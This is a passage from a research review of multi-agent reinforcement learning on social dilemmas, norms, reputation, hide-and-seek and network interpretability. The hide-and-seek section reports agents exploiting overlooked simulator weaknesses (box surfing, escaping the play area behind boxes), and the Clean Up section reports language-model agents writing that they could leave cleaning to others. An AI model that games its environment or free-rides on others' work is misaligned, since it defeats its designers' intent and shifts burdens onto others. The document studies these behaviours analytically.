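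Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack. Both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so the type of dilemma does not explain why network size had opposite effects. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the agents had to learn. In Gathering, picking apples requires little attention to the other agent, but hitting a moving rival requires aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because an agent must keep track of its partner. Larger networks therefore made the more difficult behaviour more common in both games.

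Other changes had the same effect in both games. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more, which makes sense in Gathering, where removing a rival benefits an agent only later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less, perhaps because the extra experience helped them dodge the beam in Gathering and coordinate in the other game.

The explanation for the effect of network size is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues offered it after seeing the results and did not test it separately. One test would be to widen the beam, which would make aiming easier without changing what an agent gains by removing its rival. If the explanation is right, agents with small networks should then become nearly as aggressive as those with large ones.

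In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a post for a general audience, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) compared their agents to *homo economicus*, the rational decision-maker of economic theory. Their paper makes the more modest claim that the model covers only cooperation that arises by habit and not by deliberation, because the learning method resembles a leading theory of how animals form habits. This claim fits the results better, since the behaviour of a perfectly rational agent would not depend on how hard a skill is to learn.

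Since these two games, researchers have built many other sequential social dilemmas, and *SocialJax* (2025) is a suite for evaluating learning agents on them.

### A stag hunt the agents could learn but did not

If ease of learning matters, agents might miss a rewarding strategy because they never get good enough at it to find out how much it earns. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) reports a case that looks like this. Two agents shared a 5 × 5 grid with a stag and two plants. If both agents stood on the stag's square, each earned 25. An agent that reached the stag alone lost 1, and an agent that reached a plant earned 2. Each agent could score only once per episode and then stayed where it was until the other had scored too.

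They built eight versions of this world by varying where the agents started, where the stag started and how the stag moved. Each agent had its own policy and learned from its own reward. Each version had five training runs of 4 million steps.

| Stag's movement | Agents' starting squares | Stag's starting square | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the nearest agent | fixed or random | fixed or random | mostly hunting together |
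| Random | fixed | random | mostly hunting together |
| Random | fixed | fixed | foraging |
| Random | random | fixed | foraging |
| Random | random | random | foraging |

In the three foraging worlds, the pair's combined reward rarely rose above 4, although hunting together was worth 50. Yasir and colleagues considered several explanations.

Hunting might have been so difficult in these worlds that foraging was the best policy. The test was a curriculum, a sequence of training stages that starts with an easier or more instructive task. In the first stage, foraging earned the agents nothing and every step lost them half a point, so they had good reason to learn to hunt. In the second stage, the original rewards returned. The agents continued to hunt, and pairs averaged between 8 and 15 points each, compared with about 2 for pairs of foragers. Hunting did not always succeed, but it was clearly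 the better policy.

The curriculum results also suggest that the agents did not need to remember earlier steps, because the agents that learned to hunt had no more information than those that did not.

The agents might also have needed more training or better learning settings. Yasir and colleagues searched for better settings, including ones that encourage exploration, and then trained the agents for twelve times as long, but they still foraged.

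The payoffs do not explain the foraging either. Yasir and colleagues let the hunting and foraging policies play each other, as Leibo and colleagues had done. In the world with fixed starting squares and a randomly moving stag, the average payoffs were roughly these:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 15.3 | 0.4 |
| **Agent forages** | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting is the better choice when 15.3p + 0.4(1 − p) > 2, or when p is above about 11%. The thresholds in the other two foraging worlds are about 14% and 19%, compared with 75% in the first section's stag hunt, so in these worlds an agent should hunt even if it seriously doubts that its partner will. Yasir and colleagues call foraging the risk-dominant equilibrium, but in a two-by-two game that term normally refers to the equilibrium that is the better choice over the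 wider range of beliefs about the partner, which here is hunting.

They also trained a single policy to control both agents and maximise their combined reward. This removes the social dilemma, because there is no separate partner who might not cooperate, but the policy still earned similarly low rewards in the same three worlds. The risk that a partner won't cooperate therefore cannot fully explain the foraging.

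The remaining possibility is that untrained agents hardly ever discover how much reward hunting together brings. The thresholds above apply to agents that already know how to hunt. An untrained agent has to land by luck on a moving stag at the same moment as its partner, whereas plants stand still and reward it immediately. The agents are more likely to catch a stag by luck if it walks towards them, which would explain why they ended up hunting in all four worlds where it did.

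Yasir and colleagues attribute the foraging to the complexity of the environment, meaning how many of its features are random. This explanation does not fit all of their results, because agents foraged when only the stag's movement was random but hunted when its starting square was random as well.

The learning method also matters, as it did in the stag hunts of the first section. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes agents with adjustable risk aversion in a 9 × 9 stag hunt. The less cautious agents learned to hunt together and earned a team reward near 60, while the most cautious earned about 20. But when partners began to behave erratically, the hunters' rewards fell sharply, while the cautious agents kept most of theirs. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), several learning algorithms played a stag hunt defined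 only by a payoff table. Three learned to hunt together in all 30 runs, and the others did not do so consistently.

### How a pointless taboo helped agents enforce a useful one

Many societies forbid harmless foods. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) showed how such a "silly rule" could benefit a group of learners.

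Their agents foraged for berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. An agent that ate it got only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps later. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which colour was poisonous. The agents also had a beam that took 20 points from its user and 35 from its target.

A taboo changed the payoff for using the beam. Eating a forbidden berry marked an agent with a colour change that the other agents could see but it could not. Hitting a marked agent earned the user a net 15 points and removed the mark. Each hit still lowered the group's total, by 20 points if the target was marked and by 55 if it was not.

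| Condition | Forbidden berries | Populations | Did agents learn to avoid the poison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | none | 5 | no |
| Important rule | the poisonous one | 15 | yes |
| Silly rule | the poisonous one and a harmless one | 15 | yes, sooner and more reliably |

Each population had twelve agents, eight of which played in each episode. After the initial learning, groups with either set of rules earned more reward than groups without rules, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods to compare the two sets of rules. Groups with the silly rule earned more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods. The test statistics imply large differences, of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations between populations, and the first two remain significant after correction for ten comparisons. This advantage in total reward did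 not last to the end of training, but the agents with two taboos continued to avoid the poison better.

The order in which the agents learned explains this. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, because those shots only lost them points. Next they became better at hitting marked ones. They learned to avoid forbidden berries last, because they could learn this only once punishment came quickly enough after eating one. Agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately, but chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence. A second taboo produces more offenders early on, which gives the agents more practice at enforcement, and their improved enforcement then teaches everyone to avoid the poison.

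Köster and colleagues tested what individual agents had learned by freezing their policies at 20 points in training and placing each agent in an otherwise empty room with one berry or one marked agent. Agents from the silly-rule populations were quicker to punish and slower to approach the poison. Populations that punished more readily early in training later approached the poison less. This correlation was strong with one taboo (−0.86) but weaker and not statistically significant with two (−0.46).

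The experimenters added the second taboo themselves and held everything else fixed, so it is safe to say that the taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that it did so by providing practice is less direct. The experimenters could test this by marking a few agents at random early in training, which would give the others practice without forbidding a harmless food.

In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster and colleagues varied the simulated world. The benefit of the silly rule tended to be larger with more players, more kinds of berry and a longer delay before the poison took effect, though none of these trends was steady. Some populations relapsed into punishing unmarked agents when they had only the important rule, but none did when they had both rules.

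These results concern how agents learn to enforce rules that already exist. Köster and colleagues rewarded agents for punishing others, which Axelrod's norms game did not, and they say they have not shown why punishment would evolve. They also say that even if silly rules benefit a group, that is not enough to conclude that human societies have them for this reason.

Silly rules may also serve as signs of group membership, or people may keep them because they cannot tell which of their inherited rules matter. Such rules can spread even when they do not help anyone learn. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents inferred rules by watching each other and tried to comply with them. They came to share a set of norms without any enforcement, and many of these norms had no use.

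Researchers have since used silly rules to study language models too. *Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", to test whether a model can learn the rules of a community. Such a rule is unlikely to appear in the model's training text, so a model that follows it probably learned it from the community.

### Do grid worlds model resource use better than payoff tables?

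In all three experiments, the agents' final behaviour depended partly on what they could easily learn. A payoff table misses this because it lists what each choice is worth but not how hard it is to carry out. The evidence that ease of learning mattered is weakest for Gathering and Wolfpack, where nobody varied the difficulty of the skills directly. It is better for the stag hunt, where earlier training in hunting changed the outcome under the same final rewards, and for the taboos, where an extra rule sped up the learning of an old one.

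Hertz, Koster and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond the Matrix* that this and other omissions make payoff tables a poor model of how people use shared resources. The review brings together psychology, sustainability research and computer science, but it is not neutral, since two of its four authors also worked on the taboo study and one of those two led the work on Gathering.

Payoff tables are useful because experimenters can run the same simple game all over the world, calculate the best strategy and see how people depart from it. But players usually choose from a short list of options whose consequences they know in advance. Research on long-lasting fisheries has found that their rules mostly govern where, when and how people may fish, rather than how much they may catch. Such rules can apply in a grid world because it has places and times, which a choice between "restrain" and "overfish"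 lacks.

Hertz and colleagues also point to similarities between agents and people. In one grid world, agents harvested fruit that could not grow back once a patch was bare. They learned to drive others away with a beam, which created territories, made the harvest more sustainable and increased inequality. People in laboratory experiments who could talk but not punish each other also divided up the space, into regions of equal size. Because the agents used force while the people reached an agreement, the resemblance does not show that both divided the space for the same reasons. The comparison is closer for turn-taking in Clean Up, a river-cleaning game that both agents and people have played.

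These agents differ considerably from people. People bring a lifetime of experience to a new task and can learn it quickly, whereas the agents start from random networks and need millions of steps. People in commons experiments cooperate much better when they can talk, and Hertz and colleagues know of no model of this kind that explains why. Purely self-interested learners also tend to defect in dilemmas where people often cooperate. They do cooperate when researchers give them extra rewards, for example for equal outcomes, which shows that such a motive would be enough to produce cooperation but not that it is why people cooperate.

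Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) make a more general argument in a post about the taboo study. To write down a payoff table, a modeller has to know how everyone's actions combine to produce the payoffs, and nobody fully knows this for fisheries or forests. In a grid world, the payoffs follow from the rules of the map. But someone has to write those rules, including how much reward a punishment takes away and how long a poison takes to act, and for a real community these numbers may be as hard to measure as the payoffs in Axelrod's model. Grid worlds are more useful than payoff tables when the important facts can be observed, such as where the fish gather, when the season opens and who can see whom.

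Leibo and colleagues set a sensible standard in 2017: a more realistic model is worth having only if it leads to different conclusions. Gathering and Wolfpack meet it, because agents' capacity had opposite effects in two games that can share the same type of payoff table. None of the three experiments included people, so they can't show whether the different conclusions are also better ones. A good first step would be to repeat the wider-beam test with people, who can play Gathering too. If the difficulty of a skill affects people as it seems to affect the agents, they should attack each other more when aiming is easier, even if the benefit of removing a rival stays the same.

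## River cleaning by learning agents and by human groups

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have so far come closest to directly comparing grid-world agents with people. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, they had learning agents and 120 people play versions of the same game, Clean Up, in groups of five. Both agents and people cleaned a shared river more when they could see who else had been cleaning it.

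### The game

Clean Up takes place on a map of 23 × 16 squares with an orchard and a separate river. Players score by walking over apples. Pollution builds up in the river at random, and the dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow back. Players can remove pollution with a cleaning tool, but they have to leave the orchard to use it, while the others can keep collecting apples. A clean river is therefore a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped clean it.

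The chance that an apple grows back at any step is

P × (D − F) / (D − A)

Here F is the polluted share of the river, and P is the highest chance, which applies whenever F is below A. No apples grow once F is above D. For the agents, P was 0.03, A was 0 and D was 0.32. People and agents react at different speeds, so Hughes and colleagues made apples grow more easily for the human players, setting P to 0.067, A to 0.3 and D to 0.6. When 16% of the river is polluted, apples grow at half the maximum rate for the agents and at the full rate for people. At 45%, they grow at half the maximum rate for people and not at all for the agents.

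To check that people faced a social dilemma, Hughes and colleagues divided the participants in each episode into cleaners and free riders, according to how long they had spent cleaning. These are the average numbers of apples each ate:

| | The other four clean | The other four free ride |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cleans** | 372 | 150 |
| **Player free rides** | 466 | 110 |

A player does better by free riding when everyone else cleans, but by cleaning when nobody else does. In the previous section's terms, this is greed without fear, as in the game of chicken. Somebody therefore has a selfish reason to clean, and the difficulty is settling who will do it. The figures come from players' own choices, so part of the difference may reflect skill.

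### A reward for keeping up with the group

Agents that care only about their own apples usually fail to keep the river clean, so researchers have given them extra rewards that stand for social motives. An inequity-averse agent, for example, loses reward when it earns too much more than the average of the others. This gives it less reason to eat while others clean, and some reason to clean so that they can earn more. Other agents aim for a particular ratio between their own rewards and everyone else's, imitate how "nice" their partners are, or earn a bonus for influencing what others do. All these motives can produce cooperation in Clean Up. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) tests a combination of altruism and a fairness objective there.

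Hughes and colleagues needed a motive whose influence they could change in people within an hour. They chose the concern for reputation, which anonymity should weaken. Each agent received its ordinary reward from the game plus a reputation reward:

r = −α·max(c̄ − c, 0) − β·max(c − c̄, 0)

An agent's score for recent cleaning, c, rises by 1 whenever the agent cleans and shrinks by 3% at every step, so it halves after about 23 steps without cleaning. The group's average score is c̄. Each agent had its own α, drawn from the range 2.4 to 3.0, and its own β, drawn from the range 0.16 to 0.20.

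Suppose α is 2.7 and β is 0.18, and one agent has a score of 5 while the other four have 0. The group average is 1.

- The cleaner is 4 above the average and loses 0.18 × 4 = 0.72.
- Each of the others is 1 below the average and loses 2.7 × 1 = 2.7.

The penalty for being below the average is 15 times the penalty for being above it by the same amount. The agents that did nothing receive the largest penalty, and they can reduce it by cleaning.

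The reputation reward is zero whenever all five scores are equal, even if nobody cleans. It penalizes agents for cleaning less than the others but doesn't directly reward cleaning, so when one agent cleans a little by accident, the rest can start cleaning too. Hughes and colleagues base the formula on competitive altruism, the idea that people compete to appear more generous than their peers. The formula captures only half of that idea, because an agent never gains by cleaning more than the others.

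### The two conditions and the results

The 120 participants, from a University College London pool, formed 24 groups of five. Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions, with half the groups starting in each. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each player had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players all looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned half a penny per point on top of a fixed payment.

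The players noticed the difference between the conditions. Afterwards, 94% said they had paid attention to the five bars. On a seven-point scale, their concern about what others thought of their cleaning averaged 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

Hughes and colleagues trained a separate population of 120 agents for each condition. Every agent had its own neural network and learned from 100 million steps of play in randomly drawn groups of five. The researchers then tested the frozen policies in 24 groups, for seven episodes each.

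| Average per group and episode | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | F | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 1090.7 | 396 | 337 | 199.4 |
| Group return (points) | 604 | 339 | 2030.3 | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 |
| Turn-taking (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 758.3 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 |
| Territoriality (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.58 | 432.0 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 138.4 |

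The F statistic compares the difference between conditions with the variation within them. With 1 and about 310 degrees of freedom, every difference in the table is significant at p < 0.0001.

Identifiable groups cleaned more and earned more points than anonymous ones among both agents and people, but the differences were much larger among agents. Identifiable agents cleaned 41% more and earned 78% more, while identifiable people cleaned 18% more and earned 25% more. Anonymous groups of people still did 85% as much cleaning as identifiable ones and earned 80% as many points, so Hughes and colleagues overstate the effect when they conclude that anonymity "destroys" human cooperation in this game.

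### Did people really take turns?

Hughes and colleagues also report that agents and people both solved the game by taking turns. They measure turn-taking from the order in which players enter the river to clean. Each entry gets a value based on how many entries other players have made since that player's last one: 1 for none, 0.75 for one, 0.5 for two, 0.25 for three and 0 for four or more. The turn-taking score is 1 minus the average of these values. It is 0 if one player does all the cleaning and 1 if all five rotate perfectly.

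A group with no system at all does not score 0, however. If each of the five players is equally likely to enter next, the chances of zero, one, two or three entries in between are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and 0.1024. The average value is then

0.2 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.75 + 0.128 × 0.5 + 0.1024 × 0.25 ≈ 0.41

and the score is about 0.59. Identifiable agents, at 0.75, were clearly doing something more orderly than this. People scored 0.62 when identifiable and 0.58 when anonymous, so on average their order was hard to tell from a random one.

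The score also rises when more players take part, even if they follow no order. Three players who enter at random, while the other two stay in the orchard, score only about 0.40. The small rise among identifiable people could therefore mean that they cooperated by sharing the cleaning more evenly, without following a rota.

Groups with higher turn-taking scores earned more, among both agents and people. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, turn-taking accounted for 47% of the effect of identifiability on the agents' return and 29% of its effect on people's. But nobody assigned groups to take turns, so more cooperative groups might have shared the work more evenly and also earned more for other reasons.

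The territoriality score measures how little the players' cleaning areas overlap, and a score of 1 means no two players cleaned in the same place. The score fell for both agents and people when players were identifiable, so neither group responded to identifiability by dividing up the river. The extra cleaning may explain some of the fall, because players who spend longer in the river cover more of it and are more likely to overlap.

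### Is turn-taking easier to learn?

A group could keep the river clean by rotating or by giving each player a stretch of it. Hughes and colleagues explain the preference for rotation through Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point. When a game has several equilibria, players may coordinate on the one they all find most prominent, such as a default. Game theorists have found prominence hard to model because it is not part of the payoffs. Hughes and colleagues propose defining one kind of prominence as learnability, so that an equilibrium is a focal point for a population if it is the easiest for its members to learn.

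They suggest that Clean Up favours turn-taking for two reasons. First, a player in the orchard who sees a cleaner come back can expect the apples to dwindle soon unless someone else goes to clean, and this signal is reliable enough that players can readily learn from it when to clean. Second, territories are hard to discover by accident, because an agent that moves at random is unlikely to stay within a small patch of river, and five such agents are even less likely to keep to five separate patches. People don't begin by moving at random, but video games often reward players for exploring the whole map, so people may rarely discover territories by accident either.

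This explanation makes a hard-to-define idea measurable, and it fits the previous section's evidence that agents often settle on what they can easily learn. But Hughes and colleagues did not measure how hard either solution was to learn, and there are reasons to doubt the explanation.

The reputation reward itself favours rotation. Each agent's score fades within a few dozen steps, so an agent that has just cleaned tends to be ahead of the group, and one that has not cleaned for a while tends to be behind. The penalty is 15 times as steep for being behind as for being ahead, so the agents that have waited longest have the strongest reason to clean next. The reward depends on when agents clean but not where, so it does not similarly encourage them to form territories.

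Earlier work on the game also complicates the explanation that turn-taking won simply because random exploration rarely leads to territories. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) reported the same experiment four years earlier in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*. They note that agents in previous Clean Up studies had used various spatial and temporal strategies, depending on their built-in motive. If exploration were the whole explanation, the motive should have made less difference.

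The human groups showed little sign of learning a solution during the experiment. Their returns did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition. Each comparison involved only 12 groups, so it could have missed a modest improvement, and turn-taking scores did differ between the first and second halves of the session. Still, participants may have arrived with the idea that everyone should do a share of an unpleasant job. Learnability could explain how such a habit arose, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

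### What anonymity changed

The agents started the experiment with a motive that people may or may not share. Hughes and colleagues describe it as a nudge that helps agents discover cleaning, and they report that after training the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. This is hard to reconcile with the printed formula. Identifiable agents earned about 0.12 points per step. With α at 2.7, an average shortfall of only 0.045 would cancel those points, yet a single act of cleaning changes a score by 1. Either the formula omits a scaling factor or the motive is much stronger than a nudge.

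The agents also did not have to work out that cleaning was the behaviour that counted, because they received everyone's cleaning scores as a separate input. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this built knowledge of the norm into the model. People got similar information from the tutorials and the bars on the screen.

Anonymity meant different things for agents and people. For people, the colours and the other players' bars disappeared. For the agents, according to Hughes and colleagues, heavy noise corrupted the information about cleaning. McKee and colleagues give the same statistics but describe the condition as a limit on how far away an agent could register others' cleaning (9 squares). Under either description, the agents calculated their reputation reward from the degraded information, so anonymity changed what they were trying to achieve as well as what they knew. People earned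 the same half penny per point in both conditions.

People may also have cleaned to avoid fines when others could recognise them. Players could fine each other, which took 4 points from the sender and 40 from the recipient. Free riders are easier to punish when they have their own colour and a bar that shows how little they have cleaned. Participants' greater concern about what others thought could reflect a wish for a good name, fear of a fine, or both. Hughes and colleagues did not vary the fining tool, so the experiment cannot separate these motives. They do not claim that reputation must explain the human result.

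### Would other motives have failed?

Hughes and colleagues argue that the rival motives would not reproduce the effect of anonymity, because none of them requires an agent to know who is who. Inequity aversion depends on how rewards are distributed, imitation on how nice the others are, and social influence on how others respond.

The reputation reward also doesn't depend on telling players apart, because it uses only the agent's own score and the group's average. If five indistinguishable players could see that average on a screen, the formula would give them the same rewards as before. The agents in the anonymous condition cooperated less because they lost reliable information about how much others cleaned. An inequity-averse agent might also cooperate less if it lost reliable information about what others earned. Hughes and colleagues offer their view of the rival models as a belief and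 don't report running those models under anonymity, which would be needed to settle the question.

An experiment in which people see the group's average but no individual bars or colours could also help. If people simply dislike falling behind the average, as the formula assumes, they should clean about as much as identifiable players do. If they care about being recognised or fined, their cleaning should drop towards the anonymous level.

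### The case for collecting stylized facts

In 2021 McKee and colleagues presented the model as accurately predicting where and when people would cooperate. In 2025 Hughes and colleagues wrote that the most important contribution was instead to establish two stylized facts about people in this game: they cooperate when they can identify each other and track contributions, and much less when they are anonymous. Other models may reproduce both facts. As experiments add more facts, researchers can compare models by how many each reproduces.

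This is a sensible programme, and the more modest claim fits the evidence better. A model can match one regularity for the wrong reason, but it is much less likely to match a long and varied list by luck. So far the list has only two facts, the amount of cleaning and the group's return, and both come from the same comparison. Because cleaning makes apples grow, a model that gets the first right will usually get the second right. The results for agents and people also agree only in direction, and their sizes could hardly be compared, since the two played with different rivers and episode lengths.

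The model also does not explain where a concern for reputation comes from. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents evolved altruistic motives when group members' evolutionary success was linked, but not when each agent's success depended only on its own rewards.

### Newer models of reputation and cleaning

In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) object to building in a reward for good reputation, because this assumes from the start that a good reputation is desirable. Their agents learn both how to judge others and how to act on those judgements. In two games, one where players can give up some reward to help a partner and one where they collect coins, the agents came to cooperate and to judge others in a similar way. Song and colleagues say that the agents learn entirely from the rewards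 of the game, but the training method also builds in some conformity by pulling each agent's judgements towards the average of its neighbours'. They did not test the model in Clean Up, so it is not yet a rival explanation of the human results.

Anonymity both deprived the Clean Up agents of information and disrupted their reward, and another experiment helps to separate these effects. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) varied how far agents could spread their opinions of each other, while still rewarding them according to the whole population's opinion of them. Ten agents played Harvest, a grid world in which apples stop growing back once a patch is bare. Agents without a reputation reward ended with about 50 apples each, while agents with one collected more than 110, even when they could not share opinions. Wider sharing raised returns further, though sharing with everyone made them less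 equal. Losing gossip therefore did limited damage when the reputation reward stayed intact. This suggests that the Clean Up agents may have suffered more from the damage to their reward than from the loss of information, but it is only a hint because the games and reward formulas differ.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of five language-model agents a harder version of Clean Up, in which they had to discover how to combine tools to remove different kinds of waste. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could recognise each other and keep notes over five trials on the same map. For nearly every model, cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents as the trials went on. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 kept both cleaning and returns high, which suggests specialisation. Several other teams cleaned less and earned less, and some agents wrote in their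 notes that they could leave the cleaning to others.

When five different models played together, the Claude agent kept cleaning even after noticing that another agent never did. The river stayed productive, but Claude earned far less than it had in a team of Claude agents, and the agents that cleaned least gained the most. Seeing who did the work was not enough to make these agents share it. The tools may have encouraged specialisation, since an agent that has found a combination that works has good reason to keep using it. Each model also played only three versions of the game. Still, the results add a third way of keeping a river clean, in which a few players do most of the cleaning. Neither the turn-taking score nor the territoriality score would show whether those players had agreed to this or were being exploited.

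## Hide-and-seek and swarming: watching behaviour and looking inside the network

Scores for turn-taking or territory describe what a group does but not how its members decide what to do. When the agents are neural networks, researchers can also record the values inside them and change those values to see what happens. This is useful in cases like OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, where the agents behaved as if they planned ahead but nobody could tell from their behaviour whether they did.

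### Six strategies from one reward

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues had two teams of one to three agents each play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers could not move and nobody earned anything. After that, each hider earned 1 point per step if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, while each seeker got the opposite. Agents lost 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

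| Total episodes | Side | New strategy | What it changed for the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the start | both | seekers chase, hiders run | hiders are exposed in the open |
| about 25 million | hiders | build a shelter from boxes and walls and lock it | chasing stops working |
| about 100 million | seekers | drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | a shelter alone is no longer safe |
| about 110 million | hiders | lock the ramps far away before building | seekers cannot bring a ramp to the shelter |
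| about 380 million | seekers | climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter | any unlocked box is a danger |
| later | hiders | lock every box before building | seekers have nothing to ride |

The rules for reward stayed the same, but what an action could earn depended on what the opponents had learned. A seeker gains little from a ramp while the hiders are in the open. Once the hiders are in a locked shelter, a seeker that happens to use the ramp to jump in earns a reward it can hardly get any other way, and learning makes the jump more likely next time. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a series of tasks that competing agents create for each other. In the grid-world stag hunt, Yasir and colleagues had to design the easier first stage themselves.

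Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the last stage. Box surfing, as they call the ride, works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while it stands on a box and holds it. The agents also exploited other weaknesses, for example by running out of the play area behind a shield of boxes. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Competition explains why the agents kept finding new strategies, but which ones they found depended on the details of the simulator, including some its designers had overlooked.

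### What the sequence depended on

Producing all six stages took large batches of experience as well as competition. By default, each update of the networks used 64,000 short stretches of play. Training was nearly as efficient with 32,000 but never converged with 16,000 or 8,000. In these tests of scale, the default model took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than in the main account.

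Training the policy also relied on a critic, a second network that estimates future reward. Unlike the agents, the critics could see the whole world. When Baker and colleagues limited the critics to what the agents saw, agents trained with the same amount of computing never progressed beyond using ramps.

Varying the environment also mattered. One hider and one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shapes still went through all six stages, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. Without walls, the full mix of team sizes and boxes produced four stages, and one-against-one games produced only two. This is probably because some random layouts need only a box or two to close off a shelter, so hiders can discover the strategy there by chance and then use it in harder layouts. Baker and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

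### What the hide-and-seek agents could do elsewhere

To find out what skills the agents had acquired, Baker and colleagues trained them on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. For comparison, they also trained two other kinds of network on these tasks, some with no earlier training and some that had been trained to seek out unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the novelty-seekers and the untrained networks on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and moving boxes to marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at keeping count of boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. They eventually built shelters around a cylinder as well as the untrained networks did, but learned a little more slowly, even though they had practised building shelters for millions of episodes.

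Agents from the last stage of training did 20% better than those from the first on the lock-and-return task, which suggests that their memory or navigation had improved. On the two building tasks, agents that had never used a tool did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents had learned the skills but could not reuse them because they were too entangled with the rest of the network. The agents may equally have learned something narrower than "how to build a shelter", and the tests cannot distinguish between these explanations.

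### What watching leaves open

A hider that drags a ramp away before the seekers can move seems to foresee what they would do with it. It might be planning, by working out the consequences of several possible actions. It might have a model of what seekers do with ramps. Or it might just grab a ramp whenever it sees one and preparation time remains. It could learn to do that from millions of episodes alone, if locked ramps led to higher reward in them.

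Testing a hider in new situations can help narrow down the explanations for its behaviour. If the experimenter seals a ramp in a room that seekers cannot enter, a hider that predicts their actions should ignore the ramp, while one that follows the simple cue should still go after it. But a hider that ignores the ramp may only be following a better cue, such as whether the ramp is reachable. Behavioural tests can still reveal a lot, as they do for frozen pricing policies, and researchers can also fit short programs to an agent's choices, as they have for rock-paper-scissors. Looking inside the network provides a different kind of evidence.

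### Attribution and response maps

One way to start is to ask which inputs affect the agent's actions. Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated predators and prey in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*. When a predator and a prey touched, the predator gained 1 point and the prey lost 1. Movement carried a small penalty. The prey learned to herd together and face the same way, even though nothing rewarded them for grouping.

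Mi and colleagues used SHAP, an input-attribution method that divides the difference between a network's output and its average output among the inputs. It adds the inputs one at a time, in different orders, and averages how much each one changes the output. Suppose a prey turns 10 degrees more than usual when a predator is both close and on its left, but not when only one is true. Whichever input is added second gets credit for all 10 degrees, so on average each gets 5. A prey that turns 5 degrees because the predator is close and another 5 because it is on the left would produce the same attribution. SHAP therefore measures how much each input contributed, but not how the network combines them.

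The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how prey turned, and no input had much influence on their acceleration. Mi and colleagues checked this by fixing the prey's acceleration at the maximum, and the prey still formed compact groups. They also retrained prey without information about which way their neighbours faced, and these prey still lined up, but prey retrained without relative positions did not coordinate at all. Retraining shows what agents need in order to learn a behaviour, but it produces a new network, so the original prey may still have used their neighbours' orientation.

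A response map shows what a policy would do in many places. Mi and colleagues placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at every point of the map and recorded how sharply it would turn. The turning changed abruptly along lines equally far from the two nearest predators, which are the boundaries of a Voronoi diagram. The other prey gathered on these lines and moved along them. This suggests how a herd can form without attraction between its members, since prey that flee to the same line end up together.

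Mi and colleagues conclude that the agents implicitly learned the geometry of their environment. A simpler explanation is that each prey turns away from the nearest predator, which changes exactly at these lines. The input format may also contribute to the abrupt change. The network receives the predators in order of distance, so the first entry switches from one predator to another at these lines. Training again with the predators in a fixed order would show how much of the abrupt change remains. Fleeing cannot explain why the prey still lined up with each other when there were no predators.

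The same study mapped the critic's values for robots that had to spread out inside a shape, such as a star or the letter B. At first the critic gave the empty centre a high value, and as the centre filled, the highest values moved to the edge. But the reward already required robots to explore empty areas, so the map partly reflects what the designers put into the reward. In addition, the critic only guides training, and a different network chooses the robots' movements.

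### What a probe can and cannot show

Attribution and response maps relate the network's inputs to its outputs. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the distance to a predator, from the values the network computes in between.

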